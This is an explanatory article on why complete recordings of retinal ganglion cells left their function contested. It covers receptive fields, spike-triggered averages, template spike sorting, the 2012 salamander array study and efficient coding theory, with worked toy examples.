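# Why Complete Recordings of Retinal Circuits Left Their Function Contested

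## The retina and three meanings of "function"

The retina is a sheet of nerve tissue about 0.2 millimetres thick that lines the back of the eye. It turns light into electrical signals, processes them in three layers of cells and sends the result to the brain along the optic nerve. Anatomists were drawing its cells in the 1890s, physiologists were recording from single optic nerve fibres in the 1930s, and since 2004 laboratories have recorded nearly every output cell in a small patch at once. Specialists still disagree about what those output cells compute, how the circuitry does it and what the brain gains from it. Gollisch and Meister (2010), in *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed*, thought it quite possible that their field had not "yet understood what the retina is for".

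Two physiologists can agree on every spike a cell fires and still disagree about its "function", partly because they may mean different things by the word.

### From light to spikes

Light acts first on the photoreceptors. A human eye has about 100 million rods, which work in dim light, and about 5 million cones, which provide daylight and colour vision. Both respond to light by becoming more negative inside and releasing less of the transmitter glutamate (Masland, 2012, *The Neuronal Organization of the Retina*). They therefore release the most glutamate in the dark.

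Three classes of interneuron lie between the photoreceptors and the output cells. Horizontal cells spread sideways under the photoreceptors. On the leading interpretation, they pool the light level over a local area and subtract a proportionate amount from the photoreceptors' output, so that one bright object does not swamp the rest of the scene. Bipolar cells carry the signal inward. They come in about a dozen types, and nearly every cone feeds nearly all of them. The roughly 30 types of amacrine cell are mostly inhibitory and act on the endings of bipolar cells, on the output cells and on each other.

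Ganglion cells are the retina's output cells. They receive excitation from bipolar cells and mostly inhibition from amacrine cells, and their long fibres form the optic nerve. Most bipolar cells vary their voltage smoothly, but a ganglion cell fires spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing pulses, so it must transmit information through how many spikes it fires and when. Haldan Keffer Hartline recorded spikes from single optic nerve fibres in 1938. According to Nelson's account in the online textbook Webvision, he found that some fibres fired when a light came on (ON responses), some when it went off (OFF responses) and some at both moments.

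The ON and OFF pathways split at the first synapse because their bipolar cells have different glutamate receptors. Glutamate opens channels in OFF bipolar cells, so they become active when the light dims and glutamate rises. In ON bipolar cells, glutamate closes channels through the receptor mGluR6. When light arrives and glutamate falls, those channels open and the cells become active.

The retina looks close to an ideal case for finding out how well we can understand a neural circuit by recording from it. The experimenter chooses the image and so knows the input exactly. All output leaves through the optic nerve, and Kuffler (1953), in *Discharge Patterns and Functional Organization of Mammalian Retina*, began from the fact that the nerve's spikes contain everything the brain receives from the retina. The brain sends few fibres back into the eye, so much of the early processing has to happen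 in the retina itself, as *Cannabinoids Regulate Sensory Processing in Early Olfactory and Visual Neural Circuits* points out. The retina also keeps responding to images after it is placed in a dish.

The circuit is still complex. Masland counted more than 60 types of neuron in the mammalian retina, and studies of gene activity in single cells have since raised the count for the mouse to 128, according to *Spatial organization of the mouse retina at single cell resolution by MERFISH*.

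### Receptive fields, cell types and mosaics

Each ganglion cell responds to only a small part of the image. Its receptive field is that region, together with the pattern in space and time within it that changes the cell's firing. The classic form has a centre and a surround of opposite sign. An ON-centre cell fires more when its centre brightens and less when the ring around the centre brightens, so it responds strongly to a small bright spot and weakly to an even increase in light. Zapp, Nitsche and Gollisch (2022), in *Retinal receptive-field substructure*, describe the usual formula, a narrow bell curve minus a broad one. At distance *r* from the middle of the field, the weight the cell gives to light is

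weight(*r*) = *A* exp(−*r*²/2*σ*₁²) − *B* exp(−*r*²/2*σ*₂²), with *σ*₂ larger than *σ*₁.

The formula does not specify which cells produce the surround. Horizontal cells are the textbook candidate, but Masland notes that mice and rats lack one of the two usual types of horizontal cell yet have ordinary surrounds. The inner retina, where the amacrine cells sit, contains many more sideways connections.

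Ganglion cells of the same type share shape, genes and responses, and they usually cover the retina in an evenly spaced mosaic. *The Retina Dissects the Visual Scene into Distinct Features* (Roska and Meister, 2014) reproduces a map of the large "alpha" cells in a patch of cat retina. ON alpha cells almost never lie within about 0.2 millimetres of each other, and neither do OFF alpha cells, but the position of an ON cell does not predict where the nearest OFF cell is. Researchers can therefore use regular spacing to check a classification, because a group that mixed two independent mosaics would have close neighbours.

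Anatomists also measure how much the branches of neighbouring cells overlap. Their measure, the coverage factor, is the number of cells per square millimetre times the area each cell's branches cover. With 100 cells per square millimetre, each covering 0.01 square millimetres, the coverage factor is 1, which means there are no gaps and no overlap. Many ganglion cell types come close to 1, while others reach 3 to 5. Since every type covers the whole retina, every point of the image passes through about 20 different filters at once.

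The estimate of "about 20" has always been rough. Masland lists five studies of the mouse that found 11, 12, 14, 19 and 22 types of ganglion cell. The total depends partly on how types are counted, such as whether ON and OFF versions of the same response are one type or two. It also varies between species. Humans have roughly half as many types as mice, according to Huang, Tawfik and Samuel in *Retinal ganglion cell circuits and glial interactions in humans and mice*.

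### Measuring a receptive field with random flicker

Early physiologists mapped receptive fields by hand, moving a spot of light until the cell fired. The modern method uses noise, and Chichilnisky (2001) described it in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses* in a form that many laboratories could follow.

The experimenter shows the retina a flickering checkerboard in which every square takes a new random brightness at every frame. For each spike, the computer looks up the stretch of flicker just before it, typically a fifth of a second or so, and then averages all these stretches. The result is the spike-triggered average. If *s* is the list of contrasts (differences from the mean grey) before time *t*, and *f* is the number of spikes at time *t*, then

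spike-triggered average = (sum over time of *f* × *s*) / (total number of spikes).

With a coarse display of 256 squares, three colours and 15 frames, each stretch of flicker before a spike is a list of 11,520 numbers. When these stretches are averaged, the random values even out to grey wherever brightness was unrelated to the cell's firing, leaving a short film of what tended to precede a spike. For one ON cell from a macaque monkey, the film showed a bright patch with a faint dark ring 45 milliseconds before the spike, and only grey earlier than about 200 milliseconds before it. The same flicker works for every cell under the electrodes, so researchers don't have to centre a spot on each one in turn.

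To turn this average into a prediction, one needs a model. The standard one is the linear-nonlinear model:

rate = *g*(*k*·*s*)

Here *k* is a list of weights, one for each entry of *s*. The product *k*·*s* is the sum of the contrasts, each multiplied by its weight. The function *g* converts this sum into a firing rate between zero and the cell's maximum.

A toy cell that responds to three squares of an image and has no memory shows how this works. Let *k* = (−0.25, 1, −0.25), a positive centre between two negative flanks. Let *g* be zero up to a threshold of 0.1 and increase by 40 spikes per second for each unit above it.

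| Image | *s* | *k*·*s* | Rate (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright centre | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 16 |
| Bright everywhere | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 6 |
| Dark centre | (0, −0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Fainter centre, dark flanks | (−0.5, 0.25, −0.5) | 0.5 | 16 |

Uniform light drives the cell less than a spot does, as expected for a centre-surround receptive field. The images in the top and bottom rows differ but produce the same firing rate, so one cell's rate does not identify the image, even when the rule is known perfectly.

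Chichilnisky's main result is that the spike-triggered average recovers *k*, up to a scale factor. Any stimulus is the sum of a part along *k* and a part perpendicular to it. With Gaussian noise, the stimulus with the same part along *k* and the opposite perpendicular part is equally likely. In the model, both produce the same firing rate because they have the same value of *k*·*s*. Over a long recording, the perpendicular parts therefore cancel, and the average points along *k*. To find *g*, one groups the moments of the recording by their value of *k*·*s* and averages the spike count in each group.

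The argument assumes that the cell fits the model. A cell that fired equally for a pattern and for its photographic negative would have a plain grey spike-triggered average, even if it responded strongly.

The model predicts responses to the flicker very well. Chichilnisky fitted it to a macaque OFF cell and then played a new flicker sequence repeatedly. The model predicted the cell's spike counts on the tenth run with a typical error of 0.384 spikes per time bin, compared with 0.382 for the average of the nine earlier runs. For another cell, the model's error was 0.499, compared with 0.465 for a prediction based on many repeats. Chichilnisky left open how well the model would do with very different stimuli, and results have since been mixed. Zapp and colleagues review experiments with photographs and natural films in which many ganglion cells of mice, salamanders and macaques respond differently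 from the model's predictions, particularly when there is fine detail inside the receptive field.

One kind of failure had been familiar since 1966, when Christina Enroth-Cugell and John Robson reported an experiment on cat ganglion cells. They divided the centre of a cell's receptive field into a light half and a dark half, then swapped the two. The total light stayed the same, so a cell that only adds up light should not respond. The cells they named X did not respond, but those they named Y fired a burst at every swap.

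### One cell, three questions

A cell's function can mean its input-output rule, or how it fires in response to each image. A formula like *g*(*k*·*s*) describes this rule. Function can also mean the mechanism, the cells, synapses and steps that produce the rule. People who trace connections are looking for this. Or it can mean the cell's role, which is how the rest of the system uses its signal and what the animal gains from it.

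The transient OFF alpha cell, or PV5, a ganglion cell of the mouse retina, shows how much these meanings of "function" can differ. Thomas Münch and colleagues reported in 2009 that it fires strongly when a dark spot expands within its receptive field and hardly at all when a dark spot slides across. This input-output rule is incomplete. Roska and Meister point out that every known ganglion cell, including this one, also responds to a small spot flashing in the centre of its receptive field. Zapp and colleagues report the response to approaching objects alongside two other findings: the cell adds up light almost linearly when experimenters flash photographs at it, and it is especially sensitive to a pattern that reappears after sudden image shifts like those eye movements produce. Which description seems to be the cell's rule depends a good deal on which stimuli a laboratory used.

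The mechanism for the approach response is known in outline. OFF bipolar cells excite PV5 wherever the image darkens. ON bipolar cells respond where the image brightens and drive the AII, a small amacrine cell that inhibits PV5. A dark object moving sideways darkens the image at its front edge and brightens it at its back edge, so excitation and inhibition cancel. An expanding dark object has only darkening edges, so it excites PV5 without triggering this inhibition. The inhibition has to act on the ganglion cell itself rather than on the bipolar endings, because the two edges lie in different places and signals from both must reach the same cell to cancel. The inhibition also seems to have a high threshold, which would explain why a gradual brightening elsewhere in the field does not silence the cell.

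None of this establishes PV5's role. Roska and Meister call PV5 a "looming detector", which suggests an alarm for approaching predators. That is a sensible guess, because things that move are often threats or opportunities, but they also say that such qualitative arguments need more serious testing. The cell's firing and wiring are consistent with an alarm, but also with a part in recognising recurring images, or with both. It would help to know which brain circuits use these spikes and what a mouse can no longer do without them. Such evidence exists for the ganglion cells that contain their own light-sensitive pigment, melanopsin. These cells help to set the body clock and drive the pupil, and mice that lack them have well-defined deficits.

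The wiring diagram is also a poor guide to role because a cell's role can change with the light. The AII cell inhibits PV5 in daylight, but at night it feeds rod signals into the cone pathway, and its signals then run in the opposite direction.

The ON pathway's role in vision is hard to infer from its rule and mechanism, even though the basic rule is plain and the mechanism is known down to the receptor molecule. When Peter Schiller and colleagues silenced the ON cells of monkeys in 1986, the animals' visual behaviour changed only slightly. People with a mutation that should have a similar effect have no major visual defects in light bright enough for cones. Roska and Meister infer that one member of an ON-OFF pair is enough for much of perception, which nobody could have inferred from the cells' firing or circuit. Masland's review also lists a direction-selective type of rabbit ganglion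 cell as "function unknown", although the same article explains the type's response and wiring at length.

The same rule can also be carried out by different mechanisms. A centre-surround cell has the same *k* whether horizontal or amacrine cells supply its surround. But the senses of "function" constrain one another. For instance, once we know that the synapses onto PV5 pass increases and block decreases, a model that sums all the light before applying one nonlinearity cannot be the full rule for that cell.

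The large disputes about the retina are mostly about its role, although the evidence has mostly concerned rules and mechanisms. One view is that the retina compresses images, removing redundancy so that as much information as possible fits through the optic nerve. Another is that each type of ganglion cell detects a particular feature, such as an object moving against its background, and that the retina discards much of the rest. A third is that ganglion cells firing together carry information that no cell carries alone.

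Researchers have changed their minds about this. Gollisch and Meister came to doubt that the retina is a simple filter in front of the brain, and they list Meister and Berry's *The Neural Code of the Retina* (1999) among the reviews that had treated it as one. By 2014, expecting a complete catalogue of ganglion cell types, Roska and Meister thought the debate over whether the retina compresses images or detects features could soon end, probably in a compromise in which a few types transmit something like pixels and many detect features.

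## How nearly every output cell came to be recorded

Recording ganglion cells one at a time cannot show what a patch of retina sends to the brain at a given moment. To record many cells together, physiologists laid the tissue on a multielectrode array, a flat grid of tiny electrodes. This method suits the retina because its ganglion cells lie in a sheet. *Multi-Neuronal Signals from the Retina* (Meister, Pine and Baylor, 1994) described an array of 61 electrodes that recorded spikes from up to 100 neurons in real time. Physiologists then used a randomly flickering display to obtain a simple description of each cell's responses.

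A hundred cells was still a small sample. In salamanders and rabbits, arrays of this sort recorded about 15% of the ganglion cells over them. The sample was probably biased towards large neurons, whose large signals are easier to pick out. The electrodes detected far more spikes than anyone could use. The hard part was spike sorting, or working out which cell fired each spike. Each electrode picks up several cells, each cell's signal reaches several electrodes, and neighbouring cells often fire so close together in time that their signals merge.

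Segev and colleagues (2004), in *Recording spikes from a large fraction of the ganglion cells*, made sorting easier by packing the electrodes more tightly. They used up to 30 electrodes spaced 30 micrometres apart, about the distance between neighbouring salamander ganglion cells. A spike's voltage fades to roughly a third over that distance, so every cell produces its own pattern of large and small signals across the grid. To find out how many cells they were missing, they put a fluorescent dye on the cut end of the optic nerve. The dye travels back along the fibres and fills only ganglion cells, which can then be counted under a microscope. They concluded they had recorded 80 to 100% of the cells over the array.

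But the array covered only 0.16 by 0.13 millimetres, an area smaller than a typical receptive field, so many of the cells that respond to any given point of the image lay beyond its edge. Alan Litke and colleagues had meanwhile built a 512-electrode system, which later produced most of the large recordings from monkeys. It covers about 1 by 2 millimetres, but its electrodes are 60 micrometres apart.

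Marre, Amodei and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping a Complete Neural Population in the Retina*, kept the tight spacing and enlarged the grid to 252 electrodes in a square 0.45 millimetres wide. Earlier work had found that two salamander ganglion cells up to about 0.2 millimetres apart carry overlapping information. The team chose the grid's size to record all of the about 200 ganglion cells in a circle of that radius.

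Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, shared first authorship with Olivier Marre and helped design the study, carry out the experiments and write the article. Amodei received a doctorate in physics from Princeton in 2011 with a thesis called *Network-Scale Electrophysiology*. Neurotree, an online academic family tree, lists Michael Berry and William Bialek as supervisors in its entry *Dario Amodei*. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD*, the doctoral work combined statistical models of neural circuits with new recording devices and won the foundation's thesis prize. In a 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei urged neuroscientists to consider studying artificial networks, partly because collecting data on them is much easier.

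### Sorting spikes by template

Marre and colleagues sampled the voltage on each electrode 10,000 times a second. Their program first removed slow drifts in the voltage, then flagged every sharp dip larger than six times the typical size of the noise. For each flagged dip, it listed the voltages on all 252 electrodes at that instant. Spikes from the same cell give similar lists, so the program searched for dense clumps of similar lists.

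For each clump, the program took the median of the voltage traces around its spikes. The result is a template of what the whole array records when one particular cell fires. It lasts 6.5 milliseconds and consists of 252 × 65 numbers.

Clumps alone cannot deal with two cells that fire together, because their combined signal resembles neither cell's own. The program therefore treated the recording as a sum of templates:

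voltage(*t*) = sum over spikes of *a* × *w*(*t* − *t*ₛ) + noise

Here *w* is the template of the cell that fired, *t*ₛ is the time of the spike, and *a* is its size relative to that cell's average spike. Spikes shrink when a cell fires rapidly, so *a* must be allowed to vary, but it should be close to 1 for a real spike. The program finds the template that best matches the recording, calculates *a*, and checks that it is plausible for that cell. If it is, the program subtracts the scaled template and repeats the search on what remains. Otherwise it tries another template, and after three rejections it stops trying to fit that moment.

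An invented example with two cells and three electrodes shows how subtraction separates overlapping signals. The numbers are the depths of the dips in microvolts.

| | Electrode 1 | Electrode 2 | Electrode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template of cell A | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Template of cell B | 0 | 30 | 120 |
| Recorded when both fire | 100 | 50 | 120 |
| Left after subtracting 1.04 × B | 100 | 19 | −5 |
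| Left after also subtracting 1.00 × A | 0 | −1 | −5 |

The remainder is no bigger than the background noise, which averaged 6 microvolts on a real array of this kind. The program would report one spike from each cell.

People still had to correct the templates by hand. About a fifth mixed two cells and had to be inspected and split. Other cells had two templates, often because the first spike of a burst is larger than the rest. A ganglion cell cannot fire twice within about 2 milliseconds, so if two supposed cells never fire within 2 milliseconds of each other, and their templates and receptive fields match, they are almost certainly one cell.

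To measure the error rate, Marre and colleagues added artificial spikes to real recordings at known times and ran the sorting again. The program missed or falsely detected fewer than 0.2% of spikes larger than 100 microvolts. The error rate was below 2.5% for spikes larger than 35 microvolts, a group that included 93% of the templates. When two cells with very similar templates fired within a millisecond of each other, the program sometimes missed the coincidence. This lost only about 0.2% of spikes on average in the affected pairs, but it affected the near-simultaneous firing that matters most to people who study joint firing patterns.

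### 228 cells out of 242

The array was transparent, so Marre and colleagues could photograph the dyed ganglion cells lying on it after the recording. In one retina, leaving out the borders of the array, they counted 242 dyed cells and had sorted 228 cells from the recording, or 94%. The two counts also agreed closely in small parts of the array, so cells missed in one place were probably not offset by cells counted twice in another. In a second retina they recorded about 80%, so the "up to 95%" in the article's summary is the best case.

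They also asked how completely the cells covered the image. They fitted a bell curve to each receptive field and counted the area within one standard deviation of its centre, which averaged 0.0462 square millimetres. That retina had 1,370 ganglion cells per square millimetre, so the average number of receptive fields over each point was

0.0462 × 1,370 ≈ 63.

Segev and colleagues had found that receptive fields cover each point about 60 times over. Marre and colleagues mapped the fields they had recorded and found a region of roughly 0.15 by 0.2 millimetres with at least 90% of the expected coverage. This region is much smaller than the array because a field, treated as a circle of 0.0462 square millimetres, is about 0.24 millimetres across, so a point near the edge of the array falls within the fields of many cells outside it.

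The researchers wrote that the fully covered region had virtually no "hidden variables", meaning unrecorded cells that carry a significant part of the sensory information. This claim is about the retina's output, and it is well supported there. They also noted that ganglion cells off the array can still respond to this part of the image through their surrounds.

Recording nearly every output cell let Marre and colleagues check how each cell type is arranged. They sorted the cells into seven types by how their responses to light unfold over time. Only one type, a fast OFF cell, tiled the retina, with receptive fields side by side and little overlap. The other six had coverage factors of 1.3, 3.2, 4.1, 11.7, 19.6 and 20.1, and even the type at 1.3 had pairs of cells too close together for a proper mosaic.

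Missing cells cannot explain the overlap, because finding more cells could only increase it. Either most salamander cell types do not form tidy mosaics, or some of the seven groups contain several types each. A group that covers every point 20 times could contain many separate mosaics. Marre and colleagues accepted that other measurements might divide the groups further. But earlier studies of the salamander had tried several simple measurements, including receptive field size and the response to steps of light, and found that they blurred the boundaries between types.

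### Cells that random flicker failed to map

About 8% of the cells could not be assigned to any of the seven types, because an hour of flickering checkerboard had produced no clear spike-triggered average for them. Nobody knew what made these cells fire. Most earlier studies failed to record or sort many cells, and these would probably have been among them. This recording was complete enough to show what share of the population they made up.

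A toy cell that responds equally to light and dark shows in numbers how a spike-triggered average can vanish. Let its firing rate be *r* = *s*², where *s* is the contrast averaged over its receptive field. Suppose four contrasts occur equally often:

| *s* | *r* = *s*² | *r* × *s* |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column adds up to zero, so the spike-triggered average is zero too. Yet the cell fires four times as fast at full contrast as at half contrast. The spikes that follow bright moments cancel those that follow dark ones in the average. Averaging *s*² instead of *s* over the spikes would reveal the response, because the result is 0.85, compared with 0.625 over all moments.

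The standard method can miss something even in real ganglion cells that are less symmetrical than this. Fairhall, Burlingame and colleagues (2006) note in *Selectivity for multiple stimulus features in retinal ganglion cells* that each cell carries information about a small set of features, whereas the method finds only one.

Marre and colleagues tested several explanations for their unmapped cells. The simplest, that the cells had fired too few spikes to give a clean average, could not account for all of them, because half fired faster than the rest of the population's average of 0.8 spikes per second.

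Perhaps the cells hardly responded to images at all. Ganglion cells with melanopsin, for instance, follow the general level of light and not its rapid changes. To check, the experimenters repeatedly played a 20-second film of a fish tank. The unmapped cells fired at the same moments on each run, as reliably as the others. The cells also responded reliably to a repeated 30-second stretch of the very flicker that had failed to map them. For both stimuli, Marre and colleagues worked out how much information each spike carried:

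information per spike = average over time of (*r*/*r̄*) log₂(*r*/*r̄*)

Here *r* is the firing rate at each moment and *r̄* is its average. A cell that fires at a constant rate scores zero, and one that fires at a steady rate during only a tenth of the film scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The unmapped cells scored about as high as other cells with the same average rate, so they were not simply noisy.

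Another possibility was that the cells with the lowest firing rates were selective for something that seldom occurs in random flicker. All the unmapped cells responded to a moving bar and to moving stripes, with peak rates similar to those of other cells. They also preferred similar stripe widths and speeds, so these tests revealed no unusual preference. But the tests covered only two kinds of moving pattern, and the cells could still be selective for something else.

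Marre and colleagues could not directly test the cancellation in the toy example, so they flashed uniform light and darkness at the cells and compared the ON and OFF responses. Many of the unmapped cells clearly preferred one or the other, so a balance between ON and OFF responses to large areas of light cannot account for all of them. Comparing responses to the flashes and the moving bar also showed no sign of unusually strong surrounds.

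One explanation remained possible, although the researchers did not test it. Bipolar cells have centres and surrounds of their own. A dark square might excite one OFF bipolar cell through its centre, while a bright square in the same place might excite a neighbouring OFF bipolar cell through its surround. A ganglion cell that received input from both would respond to either square, so the two would cancel in its average, although it would still be an OFF cell when the whole field darkened. This explanation depends on what happens in the bipolar cells, which the recording did not include.

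### What "complete" left out

A complete recording captures the spikes of ganglion cells but misses the photoreceptors, horizontal cells, bipolar cells and nearly all the amacrine cells. These missing cells do most of the processing that turns an image into those spikes. *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution* addresses the difficulty that a circuit's function depends on interneurons that experimenters often cannot easily reach. The study stimulated individual cones while recording one type of monkey ganglion cell, then fit a layered model to the responses. The units that the model recovered were consistent with the known anatomy of the bipolar cells. Outputs can therefore reveal something about the interneurons, but only by inference from a model and finely controlled input.

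The recordings also miss voltages below the spike threshold. A ganglion cell continuously adds up excitation and inhibition, but the array registers this only when the sum triggers a spike. A cell that receives no input can therefore look the same as one in which strong excitation and inhibition cancel. The array also picks up slow voltage changes, which physiologists attribute mainly to bipolar cells. These blend the activity of many cells, and Marre and colleagues removed them before sorting.

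An experiment can also show the retina only a tiny fraction of possible images. The squares in the 2012 checkerboard were 69 micrometres wide and changed 30 times a second. A block of six by six squares, nearly as wide as the array, can go through about 10⁶⁵ different black-and-white sequences in a fifth of a second, but an hour of flicker contains only 108,000 frames. Researchers therefore have to assume that the responses they measured generalise to images they did not show. The unmapped cells are a warning that results can depend heavily on the choice of stimulus and analysis.

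The salamander retinas had also been removed from the eye and detached from the pigmented layer behind them, and they were kept at room temperature. Eye movements no longer shifted the image across them, and any influence from the brain was gone. An array also cannot show which brain areas would have received the spikes, how those areas would have combined them, or what the animal would have done. A cell's role depends on all this, and recording the last 6% of the ganglion cells would not have supplied it.

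### Monkeys, and one retina compared with another

In monkeys, a "complete" recording usually means one that covers nearly all the cells of only a few types. The primate retina has roughly 20 types of ganglion cell. Four of them, the ON and OFF parasol cells and the smaller, more numerous ON and OFF midget cells, make up 50 to 70% of all primate ganglion cells, according to *Visual properties of human retinal ganglion cells*. In *Reconstruction of natural images from responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, Brackbill, Rhoades and colleagues (2020) recorded nearly every parasol cell over their array, and every midget cell in some areas.

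Researchers judged whether a recording was complete by the mosaic of receptive fields for each cell type. If the fields of one type cover the area evenly, with no holes, the array has recorded nearly every cell of that type. This test works well for types that tile, but it cannot reveal a type that the recording missed altogether. The dye counts in the salamander could reveal a missed type because they included every ganglion cell, whatever its type.

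Recordings are beginning to include the rarer cell types. Kling, Brackbill and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes*, identified 936 cells of 12 types in three recordings from macaques, and matched seven of the types between recordings. Some of the mosaics had gaps, because cells went unrecorded or the sorting failed. The 16 or so less common types supply about a third of the fibres in the optic nerve, yet few studies have examined how they respond to natural images.

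Kling and colleagues found that some cell types are easier to tell apart with one stimulus than with another. Two OFF types gave such similar results under flicker that the researchers could separate them mainly because their mosaics overlapped, but the two types responded quite differently to flashed photographs. For another pair of types, flicker worked better than the photographs. A catalogue of cell types therefore depends on which stimuli the experimenters used as well as on how many cells they recorded.

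Every complete recording also comes from one retina, and retinas differ. *Individual variability of neural computations in the primate retina* (2021) compares about 100 macaque recordings and reports differences in the size of receptive fields, the timing of responses and the nonlinear part of the cells' input-output rules. Unexpectedly, cells in male retinas fired at higher rates and responded faster than those in female retinas. Some features, such as the asymmetries between ON and OFF cells, were consistent across animals.

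It is not always clear how much of this variation is biological. *Non-parametric Physiological Classification of Retinal Ganglion Cells in the Mouse Retina* reported that cells of the same type fired at clearly different rates in different retinas, and even within one retina. Possible causes included real differences between cells, the part of the retina sampled, how well the tissue touched the array, and sorting errors.

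Differences between individual cells need not change what the population can convey. Brackbill and colleagues reconstructed photographs from a weighted sum of parasol cells' spike counts, fitting the weights separately for each retina. Across 66 pairs of recordings, reconstructions of the same photograph had an average correlation of 0.90, although the cells' positions and responses differed. The remaining differences in quality were largely related to receptive field size, as expected if cell spacing limits the detail the cells can transmit.

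## The view that the retina compresses images efficiently

Neighbouring points in a natural image usually have similar brightness, so a photoreceptor's signal is partly predictable from the signals beside it. If the optic nerve carried all these signals in full, it would use much of its capacity on redundant information. On the efficient coding view, the retina's main function is to remove that redundancy before the signals leave the eye.

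In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) considered three possible functions of sensory relays. The one he developed at most length was recoding messages to cut redundancy while losing little information. A relay might also detect key stimuli, such as the small moving objects a frog snaps at, or let other parts of the nervous system control what passes through. Barlow thought one relay could do all three.

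### What counts as redundant

Barlow took the definition from information theory. A message with probability *P* carries −log₂ *P* bits, so a message that was almost certain to arrive carries almost nothing. Redundancy is the share of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused:

redundancy = 1 − (information sent per second) / (maximum the channel could send per second)

In an invented example, two neighbouring points are each either bright or dark, and they match 90% of the time. A plain code gives each point its own fibre, which fires when the point is bright. A more efficient code has one fibre that fires when the left point is bright and another that fires only when the two points differ.

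| Image | Probability | Spikes, plain code | Spikes, cheaper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dark | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Both bright | 0.45 | 2 | 1 |
| Only left bright | 0.05 | 1 | 2 |
| Only right bright | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

These images carry 1.47 bits on average. Two fibres that each fire half the time could carry 2 bits, so the plain code has a redundancy of 27%. The code with less firing loses no information, because the brain could still work out both points. Its second fibre fires only 10% of the time and so can carry at most 0.47 bits. This reduces the total capacity to 1.47 bits, all of which is used. Barlow worked through a similar case and noted that one output fibre signals a relation between the inputs, namely that they differ.

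Humans have about a hundred times as many photoreceptors as optic nerve fibres, and spikes use a lot of energy, as *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* points out. Natural images also contain plenty of redundancy to remove. In *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, Atick (1992) cites work by television engineers in the 1950s which suggested that it could exceed 90%.

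*Reconciling Color Vision Models With Midget Ganglion Cell Receptive Fields* notes that the fovea, the small central region that gives us our sharpest vision, has about three ganglion cells for every cone. Signals there spread across more cells, so a shortage of fibres does not obviously favour compression in the fovea, although a limit on spikes still could.

### From natural images to a centre and a surround

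Barlow's proposal did not specify a receptive field. Later theorists derived one from the statistics of natural images.

Any image is a sum of striped patterns, some coarse and some fine. The spatial frequency *f* of a pattern is the number of stripes per degree of visual angle, and its power is the square of its amplitude. David Field found in the 1980s that the power of natural images falls roughly as 1/*f*². Most of the power is therefore in coarse patterns, so nearby points tend to match. If the power were equal at all frequencies, different points would be uncorrelated. Engineers call such a signal white, and a filter that equalizes the power across frequencies "whitens" the image.

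The filter multiplies the amplitude of each pattern by a gain, and so multiplies its power by the gain squared:

output power(*f*) = gain(*f*)² × image power(*f*) ∝ gain(*f*)² / *f*²

The output power is the same at every frequency if the gain rises in proportion to *f*. Doubling the frequency cuts the image power to a quarter, but it also doubles the gain, which multiplies power by four.

Noise puts a limit on this. The random arrival of photons, for instance, adds about the same power at every frequency, and the filter amplifies that as well. In this invented example, the image has 100 units of power at one stripe per degree and the noise has 1 unit everywhere:

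| Stripes per degree | Image power | Gain | Image power after filter | Noise power after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 25 | 2 | 100 | 4 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 4 | 100 | 16 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 8 | 100 | 64 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 16 | 100 | 256 |

At 16 stripes per degree the output would be mostly noise. A sensible filter therefore stops whitening well before that point and lets its gain fall. Atick derived the compromise by assuming that the eye first smooths the image and then whitens the result:

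gain(*f*) ∝ *M*(*f*) / √(*M*(*f*)² × (*R*(*f*) + *N*²) + *N*₀²)

Here *R* is the image power, *N*² is the power of the noise that arrives with the light, and *N*₀² is the power of the noise that synapses add later. *M* is the combined effect of the eye's optics and the smoothing. At low frequencies *R* is much larger than the noise, so the formula reduces to 1/√*R*, which rises in proportion to *f*. At high frequencies *M* shrinks, and the gain falls with it.

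The formula also predicts that the filter will whiten less and smooth more as light fades, because noise then makes up more of the signal. Recordings from cats and monkeys show this change. Atick and Redlich (1992), in *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?*, compared the theory with measurements of how well people see faint stripes at different light levels. The theory fit the measurements well, using the same constants at every light level. But people's judgements depend on the brain as well as the retina, so this was at best an indirect test of the retina's output.

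A centre-surround receptive field has the kind of gain needed for efficient compression. Srinivasan, Laughlin and Dubs (1982) interpreted the surround as a prediction of the light at the centre. The light around a point gives a good estimate of the light at that point, so the cell needs to send only the difference between the two. In a simple version that Meister (2004) presented, the response is the brightness at one point minus the average of its two neighbours, which gives weights of (−0.5, 1, −0.5). Uniform light gives no response. The gain is 1 for stripes that repeat every four points and 2 for stripes that repeat every two, so doubling the frequency doubles the gain over this range.

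The toy cell introduced earlier, with weights (−0.25, 1, −0.25), has a surround half as strong as its centre. Its gain is 0.5 for uniform light, 1 for the wider stripes and 1.5 for the narrower ones. This is only partial whitening, which is closer to what real cells do than full whitening.

### Thresholds did more than surrounds

In 2012 Xaq Pitkow and Markus Meister reported a direct test on the retina's output. They recorded 103 ganglion cells from nine salamander retinas while showing them two kinds of flicker. One consisted of uncorrelated squares. The other was "naturalistic", with the correlations across space and time found in natural scenes but no objects, edges or textures. They counted spikes in 50-millisecond windows and compared the correlation between each pair of cells with the correlation between the matching points of the image.

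Under uncorrelated flicker, cells up to about 0.3 millimetres apart were far more correlated than the image, because their receptive fields overlap and share photoreceptors. Under naturalistic flicker, the cells were much less correlated than the image. Their correlations disappeared at about 0.4 millimetres, while those in the image extended at least twice as far. So the retina removed correlations of the kind found in natural scenes, as the theory predicted.

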